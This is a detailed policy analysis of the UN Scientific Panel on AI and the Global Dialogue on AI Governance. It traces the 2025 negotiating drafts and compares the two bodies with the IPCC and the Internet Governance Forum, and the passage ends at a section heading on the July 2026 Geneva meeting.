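# The UN Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance: How They Were Designed and Whether They Can Matter

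## What did the General Assembly create in 2025, and how did states reach agreement?

On 26 August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, created two bodies on artificial intelligence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who serve in their personal capacity for three years and write a yearly assessment of AI research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly UN meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, academics and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's four-page *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), sets the rules for both and does not cover military uses of AI.

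The General Assembly can only recommend action to member states; it cannot oblige a government to regulate AI or a company to disclose anything. Its decisions do take effect within the UN's own organisation, where it can set up a body, appoint the members, give the Secretary-General tasks and approve money for them. Resolution 79/325 consists almost wholly of such internal decisions. *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, therefore says the new arrangements look "mostly powerless", although it accepts that norms can be powerful without being binding.

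Diplomats and commentators compared the plan with two older institutions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was founded in 1988. Its members are governments, but scientists write its assessments of climate research. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a UN forum that has met every year since 2006. It is open to governments, companies, technical experts and civil society, who do not negotiate texts there.

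### From an "IPCC for AI" to the Global Digital Compact

Politicians were discussing an "IPCC for AI" well before the UN took up the idea. In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on AI modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and by 2020 the plan had become the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller group outside the UN. The first step within the UN came the same year, when the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation proposed an AI advisory body, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). Secretary-General António Guterres launched the High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, according to the IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

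In its September 2024 report, the Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel comparable to existing bodies that assess the risks of climate change and atomic radiation. It also recommended a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's expertise and work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI. This account comes from *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

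In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), which had convened experts jointly with Oxford's Martin School to discuss scientific agreement on AI risk, questioned the comparison with climate. It warned that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in geopolitical rivalry and national strategic interests. The political difficulty shaped the UN talks more visibly than the scientific one, since delegations spent much of 2025 arguing over who would control the scientists.

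On 22 September 2024, UN members agreed in principle to create the Panel and the Dialogue. The decision was part of the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. Negotiations over the Compact had already exposed the main disagreement. An early draft, dated 1 April, recognised "the central role of the UN in supporting AI governance". Shortly before delegations were due to resume talks in May, the United States released a paper responding to a separate set of recommendations. Devex reported on the paper under the title *Biden administration douses UN’s AI governance aspirations*. China worked with the G77, the bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN, and promoted what Chatham House describes as state-centric governance, strict sovereignty and non-interference. The Compact left the terms of reference for the Panel and the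 Dialogue, and most of the disputes, to a further negotiation among governments.

### Eight months of drafts

In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, put ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain in charge of that negotiation, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). As co-facilitators, they chaired the meetings and wrote the drafts.

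Member states held their first two informal consultations on 17 January and 19 February 2025, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. Outside organisations could send written submissions between 1 and 21 February, and had a separate consultation on 18 February and an information session on 2 April. In *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, Rahimi-Midani (2025), an environmental scientist who has worked with UN agencies, complains that the negotiators invited civil society, academia and industry only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. The two sessions on the UN page match that count.

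On 28 February the co-facilitators issued an elements paper (United Nations, 2025), a structured overview of the possible scope, functions and governance of both bodies. It included a caution that its contents were not necessarily proposed wording for a resolution. States responded on 14 March, with Iraq speaking for the Group of 77 (2025), a bloc of developing countries. The group wanted governments to sit in the Panel's plenary and elect its bureau, while independent scientists did the assessments in working groups. It described this as a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. For the Dialogue, it asked for a separate government-led track that would produce policy recommendations or shared governance frameworks. It also pressed for capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries to acquire the skills and infrastructure that AI requires, and wanted the Panel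 itself to run fellowships or training programmes.

The European Union, on the other side, later said its priorities from the beginning had been the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to companies, academics and civil society as well as governments. CSIS found the same split more generally between Western states, which favoured an expert-driven and merit-based process, and governments that put sovereignty first. Both positions are understandable, since a country with few AI researchers and no large AI company has little influence over a body of experts chosen on reputation alone, while a report that governments have steered is easier for everyone else to dismiss.

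The co-facilitators published the first full text, the zero draft, on 19 March, five days after the G77 spoke. Delegations held five readings of it between 1 April and 12 May. A first revision (rev1) followed on 15 May, with three more readings that month. A second (rev2) followed on 4 June. In the covering letter to rev2, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) wrote that the negotiation was entering its final stage and that they would seek agreement shortly after a consultation on 11 June.

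On 17 June the digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital reported in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the G77 and China were not in a position to support the current draft, rev2. The draft gave governments a larger role than rev1 had, but not large enough for this bloc, the largest group of states. Global Partners Digital preferred rev1, under which a committee half elected by states and half named by the Secretary-General would appoint the Panel's members, and the Dialogue would be fully multistakeholder. It considered rev2 a regression on both points, towards appointment by states and a smaller role for everyone else.

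The third revision of the draft, released on 24 June, added, among other things, a plan for a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance before the Compact's 2027 review, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. CADE, a civil-society project that followed the talks, reports in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) that this plan became a point of contention. The fourth revision, dated 17 July, replaced the proposed resolution with a negotiated declaration.

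Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) started a silence procedure on rev4, giving delegations until 1 p.m. New York time the next day to object. This is a common way to close a UN negotiation. The chairs circulate a text with a deadline, and if no delegation objects in time, the text counts as agreed. An objection "breaks" the silence and reopens the matter. A government does not have to speak in favour of a text it merely tolerates, and the burden of acting falls on those that want to delay agreement.

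Rev4, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), was followed by a fifth revision, which has a file name dated 1 August and is attached to the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) of 19 August. The text that the Assembly finally adopted differs from rev4 in two substantive ways. First, nominations by member states now receive "due consideration" in the choice of Panel members, and no more than two members may share a nationality. Second, the declaration has been replaced by a requirement that the chairs of the 2027 Dialogue consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. It looks like a trade in which states that wanted a say in choosing the scientists gained some influence, while states that wanted a negotiated product from the Dialogue gave up some of what they wanted, but the bargaining took place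 in closed meetings.

### Adoption on 26 August

Yang submitted the final draft himself on 18 August, without a national sponsor, as the UN General Assembly's draft *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), document A/79/L.118. CryptoRank's *UN passes AI Modalities Resolution* wrongly names the United States as sponsor, with 123 co-sponsors, probably through confusion with an American-led Assembly resolution on AI from March 2024.

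On 26 August Yang asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the draft, heard no objection and declared it adopted. Adoption without a vote means only that no state insisted on one, which is weaker than agreement. Statements made after the adoption, preserved in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025) meeting, show that some states had considerable reservations, although Rahimi-Midani wrote that all 193 members had reached consensus. Argentina dissociated itself from the entire resolution, as it had from the Pact for the Future.

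Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, Iraq's delegate was "pleased to join consensus" and called the outcome balanced (Group of 77, 2025). The delegate also warned that the bloc's flexibility did not mean it was willing to compromise on its core priorities: capacity-building first, then meaningful participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity under a strong intergovernmental framework. Iran's delegate, whose country belongs to the bloc, complained that the text largely disregarded the G77's main requests, listing the plenary of governments, the central role of states in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years, and dedicated fellowships.

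Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said the process had been "tougher than expected" and the EU was "not entirely satisfied with the final text", but it was glad to join consensus and to show that the UN remained relevant. The UN's own press summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, omits the EU's reservation and what Argentina and the United States said about the resolution, so it suggests less disagreement than the transcript shows.

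Britain and Iran interpreted the same paragraph of the compromise differently just after letting it pass. The British delegate insisted that the limit of two members per nationality served only geographic balance, created no "country slots" and gave no government a role in designating members. Iran's delegate maintained that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of member states". Agreement on the Panel therefore depended partly on wording loose enough for each side to keep its own interpretation. The first round of appointments would be the real test of how that wording worked in practice.

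The United States accepted the text while rejecting much of the thinking behind it. Its delegate thanked Costa Rica and Spain for steering the draft to consensus, then rejected "global governance" of AI and attempts by global bodies to assert undue influence over it. The delegate described the Panel as a non-binding scientific process and dissociated the United States from the references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The delegate also argued that the Dialogue did not need to produce common understandings, and that they would get in the way of open and frank discussion. Given this objection, Washington had probably resisted the stronger versions in rev3 and rev4 too, though this is an inference because the co-facilitators' letters of June and July do not attribute positions to any delegation. By February 2026 the United States was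 no longer willing to go along with consensus. It demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's members and lost 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

### The resolution in outline

Resolution 79/325 links the two bodies in a yearly cycle. The Panel presents its report at the Dialogue, where governments and others discuss it along with topics chosen by that year's chairs. The Assembly listed seven areas for those discussions, including the safety of AI systems, gaps in capacity between countries, human rights, and open-source software and models.

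| | The Panel | The Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, at most two of the same nationality or affiliation, no UN employees | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| Who chooses | The Secretary-General recommends a list after an open call; the Assembly appoints | The Assembly President appoints two Co-Chairs for each meeting |
| What it produces | One summary report a year, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and thematic briefs on single subjects if the Panel wants them | A summary by the Co-Chairs, which states do not negotiate |
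| Link to the Assembly | The Panel's Co-Chairs report to it up to twice a year and hear views | In 2027 the Co-Chairs consult governments on common understandings |

Each pair of chairs combines a developed and a developing country. The Assembly attached the Dialogue to existing events to avoid a new stand-alone conference. After a launch meeting in New York in September 2025, it scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. The second is to meet in New York in 2027, alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation. The common understandings then feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. States may decide at that session whether the terms of both bodies continue.

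## How far does the scientific panel follow the IPCC?

Like the IPCC, the Panel assesses existing research for governments without telling them what to do about it, but the two bodies have very different structures. Governments run the IPCC and approve its most widely read texts. They have a say in who sits on the Panel but no control over what its members write. The largest bloc of states asked unsuccessfully for a body much closer to the IPCC.

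### How the IPCC works

The IPCC's member governments meet in a plenary, which sets rules of procedure covering conflicts of interest, the preparation and approval of reports and the role of experts. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for the G77 and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes this arrangement in his June 2026 essay *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The governments also elect a bureau to administer the rules. The bureau selects the writing teams, largely from people nominated by governments and observer organisations.

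IPCC authors assess the published research and draft long reports, which outside experts and governments review. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, but go through the short summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present, until no delegation objects to any sentence. A full cycle takes six to seven years.

Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to disown a finding later, because its delegates agreed to the wording. It also gives any determined delegation a chance to soften or delay a sentence. Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls this procedure the IPCC's sharpest independence problem.

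| | IPCC | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments | 40 experts in their personal capacity |
| Leadership | A bureau that governments elect | Two Co-Chairs and up to three Vice-Chairs, elected by the 40 |
| Authors | Experts whom the bureau selects, largely from nominations | The 40 members, who may consult outsiders informally |
| Rules of procedure | Set by the plenary of governments | Left open in the resolution, so the Panel writes its own |
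| Approval of the summary | Governments, line by line | The members alone |
| Main reports | Every six to seven years | Every year |
| Conflicts of interest | Confidential disclosure, reviewed by a standing committee | Compulsory disclosure, with no reviewing committee in the resolution |

The Panel could hardly report every year if 193 governments had to agree on each sentence. But because they don't have to, no government has committed itself to anything in the report.

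### Who chooses the scientists

On 19 February 2025 the Group of 77 asked for a governance model like the IPCC's, including its plenary of governments and an elected bureau with fair regional representation. Nine days later, in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the co-facilitators instead proposed a body of independent experts, with a selection committee to oversee open nominations. On 14 March the Group of 77 "strongly" rejected the committee, which it considered unnecessary if states elected the bureau themselves.

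In the zero draft, the co-facilitators tried to satisfy both sides with two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with seats divided equally among the regional groups. A response from the International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reproduces the draft paragraph by paragraph (ICC, 2025). Members of both committees would serve in a personal capacity, so governments would still have had no seats. The Expert Committee would define the research areas, appoint the working groups' chairs and oversee all outputs, while the Advisory Committee would only "contribute". This was a poor substitute for the plenary that one bloc had requested.

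Rev1 merged the two committees into a single Panel of 40 and shifted the argument to who would appoint it. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 would appoint the Panel. A new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary body of the General Assembly, would elect the states' half of this committee and meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give input. No other draft came as close to the IPCC's plenary, though the functions CADE lists do not include approving reports.

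Rev2 removed both inventions. The Secretary-General would now recommend a "closed list" of 40 names after an open call, and the Assembly would appoint them. The final resolution kept this basic procedure, but the co-facilitators repeatedly changed its conditions along the way.

| | Disclosure of interests | Limits on membership | Nominations by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev2, 4 June | Encouraged | None | Due consideration, alongside other nominations |
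| Rev3, 24 June | Required | Two per nationality, no UN employees | Due consideration, alongside other nominations |
| Rev4, 17 July | Required | Two per affiliation, no UN employees | No mention |
| Resolution, 26 August | Required | Two per nationality or affiliation, no UN employees | Due consideration, with no mention of other nominations |

The zero draft made disclosure compulsory. Rev2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* weakened that requirement, and rev3 mostly restored it. However, rev2 had explicitly covered "potential and perceived" conflicts as well as actual ones, and later versions left that phrase out. Candidates must still disclose interests that "may affect" their impartiality, but this wording leaves more to their own judgement.

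The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits how many Panel members can share a nationality or an affiliation. The limit by nationality stops the United States or China from filling a large part of the Panel, as their share of AI research might otherwise justify. The limit by affiliation stops one company from gaining many seats through staff of different nationalities. Rev4 had only the limit by affiliation, so a country with many universities and companies could have had a dozen members. The final text also restores the states' nominations, in a slightly stronger form than before because it no longer includes other nominations alongside them.

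### Legitimacy against credibility

Oweke describes a trade-off between satisfying governments, which trust a body that responds to their priorities and reflects their different circumstances, and satisfying other scientists, who trust one that works rigorously and can publish evidence governments dislike. Too much government involvement damages the science, but findings produced in complete isolation may be of no use to policymakers. In Oweke's account, developing countries wanted only a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative guidance, plus a greater role in nominations, while the Global North fervently opposed any channel of influence. This account understates the developing countries' opening position, since a plenary of governments with an elected bureau, the core of the IPCC, would give governments much more than a tenuous link.

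In April 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggested something in between, with a council of 40 states above a committee of 15 to 20 experts. The Secretary-General would draw up the list of experts and the council would approve it. Nobody with direct ties to government or industry could sit on the expert committee, but each of four working groups could include up to three specialists with industry ties. Companies and civil society would have their own advisory councils.

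Under the proposal by Morse and colleagues, the experts' text of the annual report would stand by default. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the text itself would take a two-thirds majority. The council would seek consensus on the report as a whole and, if it could not reach one, decide by a two-thirds vote. Morse and colleagues chose this over the IPCC's consensus rule because getting every government to agree would take too long for a yearly report. They cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also uses two-thirds votes for important matters.

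With all 40 states voting, a two-thirds majority is 27. A single government could therefore not block a sentence, which is a real improvement on the IPCC. But 27 governments could overrule the scientists on a matter of fact, and 14 could block the whole report. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether it seems worse for states to distort a report or to ignore it. The negotiators accepted the risk that states would ignore it. A council of 40 states may have had no sponsor, since the zero draft had already left governments without seats and the G77 wanted a full plenary.

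### A mandate to synthesise

The negotiators followed the IPCC more closely when they decided what the Panel would do. In February 2025 the Group of 77 wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly about developing countries. The elements paper added horizon scanning (a systematic look at where a technology may go next), early warnings about fast-moving systems and targeted research on gaps in capacity-building. The ICC, representing business, wanted a narrower role and asked for a clear statement that the Panel conducts no new research and only aggregates, translates and distils existing findings.

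The resolution is close to what the ICC asked for. The Panel issues assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and since rev2 the texts have described its yearly report as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The IPCC likewise does no original research and aims to inform policy without prescribing it.

These limits matter more for AI than for climate science. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist whom the members elected as Co-Chair alongside the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, explained why at a General Assembly briefing on 19 June 2026. Studies of AI's effects take months or years to carry out and publish, he said, while companies deploy the technology at scale without waiting for them (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary*, 2026, automatic transcript). The Panel can only synthesise existing research, so its work is subject to the same delay. The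 United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel nevertheless calls it an "early-warning system", a function that was in the elements paper but is not in the resolution. The Panel's thematic briefs might partly make up for the delay, since it can issue them between annual reports, but Oweke points out that they undergo less scientific scrutiny.

Some governments still hoped for more than synthesis. At the June briefing, Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Bengio answered that the Panel makes none, because recommending policies would quickly politicise it. India, a member of the same bloc, had however urged the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate and avoid prescribing policy.

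The mandate also excludes military AI, and this exclusion became stricter during the talks. The preamble of rev2 mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Global Digital Compact. In rev3 the co-facilitators wrote that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. From rev4 onwards the activities of both bodies "are limited to the non-military domain". Global Partners Digital had already objected to the milder wording in rev2, warning that it risked excluding many dual-use (civilian and military) systems with clear implications for human rights.

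The objection has merit, because the same general-purpose model can summarise medical records and help to select targets. But the final text excludes AI "for military purposes", which describes a use rather than a type of system, so the Panel can presumably study a dual-use model as long as it considers only civilian uses. One of its seven working groups covers security. The Panel would have more difficulty studying a question such as how armies are changing the market for AI, where the civilian and military sides are hard to separate.

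### The first appointments

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, so roughly one applicant in 65 got a place. Secretary-General Guterres proposed 21 men and 19 women from all five UN regions. Two of the nominees were German and two American, according to the IISD.

Britain and Iran had disagreed about whether states would have any real role in this selection, and the outcome does not settle the question. The UN's FAQ repeats that nominations from member states received due consideration, but it does not say how many of the 40 panel members had one or who assessed the applications. The American delegate complained that the selection was not transparent, according to an Associated Press story in the Inquirer, and on this narrow point the complaint seems fair.

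The main US objection was broader. On 12 February 2026 the US delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). In the recorded vote that followed, 117 states voted in favour, only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so the result is better evidence of US isolation than of enthusiasm for the Panel.

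Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the expert had close links to Russian state institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and raised a possible conflict of interest. The word "closed" had been removed from the resolution after rev2, but the Assembly still voted on the list as a whole, so a government could not vote against one name alone. In the IPCC, by contrast, governments elect the bureau and can support one candidate over another.

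Panel members serve in a personal capacity, but they can still have ties to government. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists government and international organisations among the members' backgrounds. At the June briefing, the delegates of Brazil and Poland both said they were pleased to have a compatriot on the Panel. Those remarks are harmless in themselves, but they suggest that some governments still think of members as partly theirs.

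### Rules that the Panel had to write for itself

At the February vote, Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) records a similar request from participants at a meeting a week earlier, who called for clear rules on authorship, review and decision-making authority.

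The gap arose midway through the negotiation. The zero draft assigned responsibility for research areas, working groups and outputs, although civil-society groups complained in Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue ToR and Modalities* that it was too vague. The co-facilitators then removed most of this detail in rev2. Oweke attributes the final resolution's vagueness to political expediency, since governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles. The IPCC's plenary can fix such an omission at its next session, but the Panel has no plenary, so its 40 members had to devise their own procedures. They did this mostly online, while writing a first report due less than five months after their appointment.

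By June the panel had some procedures for drafting and approving its report. Bengio told the Assembly that every member could attend the meetings of all seven working groups and read their drafts. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions. At the end, each member could read the whole report and either sign off or register disagreement, which the report would state. No member could veto the majority's view, and nobody registered a formal dissent. This arrangement is sensible, and in one respect better than the IPCC's, because a lone objector can be heard but cannot block the text.

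But an oral description is a weak substitute for published rules. Tucker and colleagues, who work at Umeå University in Sweden, read the preliminary report after its release in July 2026 and found a remark that no member endorses every point, but no explanation of how the Panel reached conclusions where members disagreed. They wanted to know what share of members counts as a consensus and what happens to minority views. Their criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to the project, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

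When the report launched on 1 July, the menu of the Panel's website (United Nations, *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*) listed the report, members, timeline, frequently asked questions and resources, but no rules of procedure or conflict-of-interest policy. It is unclear whether the Panel has published either since.

### Ties to the AI industry

Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, by Oweke's count. They include Joelle Barral, a senior research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft, both named in Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). The resolution permits this because its affiliation limit allows up to two members from each company.

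One argument for including company employees, made by the ICC, is that many breakthroughs come from the private sector and the Panel needs scientists who know the work at first hand. United Nations University (2025) likewise advised scientific panels to draw on private-sector insight, provided they avoid conflicts of interest. The Oxford proposal would have obtained much of the same knowledge through working groups and an industry council, while keeping company employees off the committee that writes the main report. Oweke doubts that the Panel can stay independent of the industry, and notes that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research.

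In June the European Union asked the Co-Chairs how they managed such conflicts in practice. Ressa listed continuing disclosure of interests, confidentiality arrangements, narrow roles for support staff and strict limits on access to meetings and documents. She said members also discuss concerns about undue influence with one another. Apart from disclosure, these measures mostly keep outsiders away from the deliberations. They do less to address a member's own conflict of interest, and Ressa did not mention any rule requiring a member with a conflict to withdraw from a discussion.

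Tucker and colleagues compared the Panel's disclosure of interests with that of other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. By July 2026 the Panel had published no individual declarations. Tucker and colleagues called for a standing committee with rules on withdrawal, but stressed that the omissions were not evidence of capture. If the IPCC is the only comparison, the Panel's lack of a known review committee matters more than its lack of published declarations.

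The issue came up again on 25 September 2026, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), a Byline Times investigation, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. It also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a company's funder is more remote than a job at the company, and it does not by itself show that anyone changed a finding. It is also much harder to spot, because a member's biography lists their employer but may not mention a donor. Published declarations would let readers judge how close such ties are.

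## Is the Global Dialogue an Internet Governance Forum for AI?

The Dialogue's first meeting, in July 2026, looked much like the IGF. Ministers, companies and campaigners shared panels, and nobody negotiated a text. But two ambassadors set the Dialogue's agenda, whereas the IGF relies on a committee in which governments are a minority. Governments are also due to hold their own consultations around the 2027 Dialogue, and the IGF has no equivalent.

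### How the IGF works

At the World Summit on the Information Society in 2005, governments agreed on the Tunis Agenda, which asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a "new forum for multi-stakeholder policy dialogue" by the middle of 2006. This forum, the Internet Governance Forum, was to discuss public policy on the internet, spread good practice, help developing countries take part and publish its proceedings. It could "where appropriate, make recommendations", but governments gave it no oversight function and called it "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding".

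The Secretary-General then set up a Multistakeholder Advisory Group to advise on the programme. Under the IGF's guidance for 2026, governments may hold up to 40 per cent of the seats, while civil society, the private sector and the technical community share the rest equally. The Secretary-General appoints the members for a year at a time, and they serve in a personal capacity. Participants propose workshops and the advisory group chooses among them, as Digital Watch's *Open Consultation and MAG meeting April 2016* (2016) describes. A small organisation can therefore get a subject onto the programme without a government's support.

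The Tunis Agenda also included concessions to those who wanted states in charge. It described policy authority over the internet as "the sovereign right of States" and called for a separate process of "enhanced cooperation" through which governments, on an equal footing, would develop principles for international internet policy. So governments had already divided internet governance once, between an open forum without powers and a process mainly for themselves. Twenty years later, the General Assembly was still recalling a working group on how to implement enhanced cooperation.

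The IGF has lasted. It began with a temporary mandate, which states renewed in 2010 and 2015, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly made the IGF a permanent UN forum as part of its review of the results of the World Summit, and asked for a proposal to fund it sustainably. The Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* reports that more than 170 national, regional and youth forums have grown up around the yearly meeting.

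In the same resolution, the Assembly asked the IGF to work on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders", which moves the IGF slightly towards what the G77 had wanted for AI. The Assembly also welcomed the new AI Dialogue but did not divide AI issues between the two forums. It expects the IGF to keep discussing emerging technologies, so both can take up AI.

| | IGF | The Dialogue |
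|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda | The Secretary-General, advised by a group in which governments hold at most 40 per cent of seats | Two ambassadors whom the Assembly President appoints, starting from seven subjects listed by the Assembly |
| Who proposes sessions | Participants, who submit workshop proposals | The Co-Chairs, after consultations; other groups can hold side events |
| Who speaks | All stakeholder groups | All stakeholder groups, with plenary time reserved for governments |
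| What comes out | Published proceedings, and recommendations where appropriate | A Co-Chairs' summary; around the 2027 meeting, also consultations among governments |
| Where it meets | In a host country, usually a new one each year | Geneva and New York in turn, next to another UN meeting |

### One forum or two tracks

In February 2025 the Group of 77 proposed two tracks. In the government-led track, governments would discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards for governance. In the other, academics, companies and civil society would discuss technical and ethical issues. The co-facilitators' elements paper then raised the possibility of "connected" tracks. On 14 March the Group of 77 rejected connected tracks but left open whether the two should have occasional links.

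The bloc argued that, because participants have different responsibilities, governments "should lead policy discussions" and the others should supply technical and ethical insight. The sentence on sovereign rights in the Tunis Agenda rests on the same idea. Governments, unlike companies or campaign groups, have to pass laws and answer for them at home. The bloc also wanted the Dialogue to stay in one place if it met only once a year, because moving it each year could make it harder for developing countries to take part effectively. This is a fair point against open forums in general, which favour organisations with staff and travel budgets, many of them from rich countries. In a meeting of governments, every state has the same formal standing.

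During the preparations for Geneva, the European Union's delegation called for a "genuine multistakeholder platform" that would go beyond traditional UN plenaries and mix the different groups within sessions (European External Action Service, *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Global Partners Digital objected that the G77 position left little room for meaningful participation, and urged negotiators to "stay away from purely state negotiated outcomes". An open forum is especially useful for AI because companies build the systems and know the most about them. Governments' own use of AI, for example for surveillance, also needs scrutiny.

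The wording changed less between rev1 and rev2 of the UN General Assembly draft than Global Partners Digital's criticism suggests. The group called rev2 a regression because it read the draft as confining stakeholders to one plenary segment. According to CADE, rev1 provided for plenary meetings with a high-level governmental segment and for "multistakeholder thematic discussions". Rev2 applied the word "multistakeholder" to the plenary instead and left the thematic discussions unlabelled. It still described the Dialogue as a whole as involving governments "and all relevant stakeholders".

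Stakeholders did lose two other things in rev2. It dropped the Co-Chairs' duties under rev1 to consult stakeholders as well as states on the summary, and to pass participants' suggestions on to the Panel. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* points out that rev2 also no longer set out an explicit mandate. Rev2 made the Dialogue a platform to "discuss" a list of topics. That brought the Dialogue closer to the IGF, though perhaps not in the way civil society had hoped.

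The later drafts hardly changed the format. Rev3 added open-source AI to the topics and specified that the Dialogue would alternate between Geneva and New York, two cities where most governments already have diplomats. The G77 did not get the separate tracks it wanted, but the drafts also didn't specify how much of the thematic sessions would go to non-governmental speakers, so the Co-Chairs would have to decide.

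### What governments would have to agree on

The drafts differed far more on what governments would do after the discussions. Under rev1, the Co-Chairs would have held informal consultations on a declaration on AI governance before each Dialogue in New York, and the General Assembly would have adopted it. The declaration would not have been binding, but states would have had to draft a new one each time, and a government that disliked it could have been publicly outvoted.

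Rev2 proposed much less. The review of the Global Digital Compact would include "a substantive chapter" on AI governance and take account of the 2026 and 2027 Dialogues. States had already agreed to hold that review, so they would not have had to negotiate a separate text. But AI would have become one subject in a larger bargain, where delegations could trade it against others.

Under rev3 of the UN General Assembly draft, the Assembly President would have appointed two new co-facilitators to consult states on a separate resolution. They would have had to consult states only once, unlike for rev1's declaration, but they would have had to finish by the Compact review. Here too, a majority could have passed the text over a minority's objections.

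Under Rev4, only governments would have negotiated the declaration, which was to set out "common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance", but all relevant stakeholders could have endorsed it. The draft made no provision for the UN General Assembly to adopt the declaration, so an unwilling state might have stayed out without voting against it. Companies and civil society groups would have had a rather odd role, since their endorsement would have lent weight to a text they had not negotiated.

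The final resolution changed "negotiations" on these common understandings to "consultations" and moved the task of running them from the co-facilitators of the Compact review to the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue. Governments are still "to agree on" common understandings, but the UN General Assembly prescribed neither their form nor a procedure for adopting them, so governments could meet the requirement with a paragraph of generalities. Stakeholders can no longer endorse the result, but their contributions are to be taken into account beforehand, which probably gives them more influence than endorsing it would have.

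The yearly meeting thus remains an open discussion, as the EU wanted, and the G77 has kept a small part of its government track outside the meeting. That part is the clearest difference between the Dialogue and the IGF.

### Geneva, 6 and 7 July 2026

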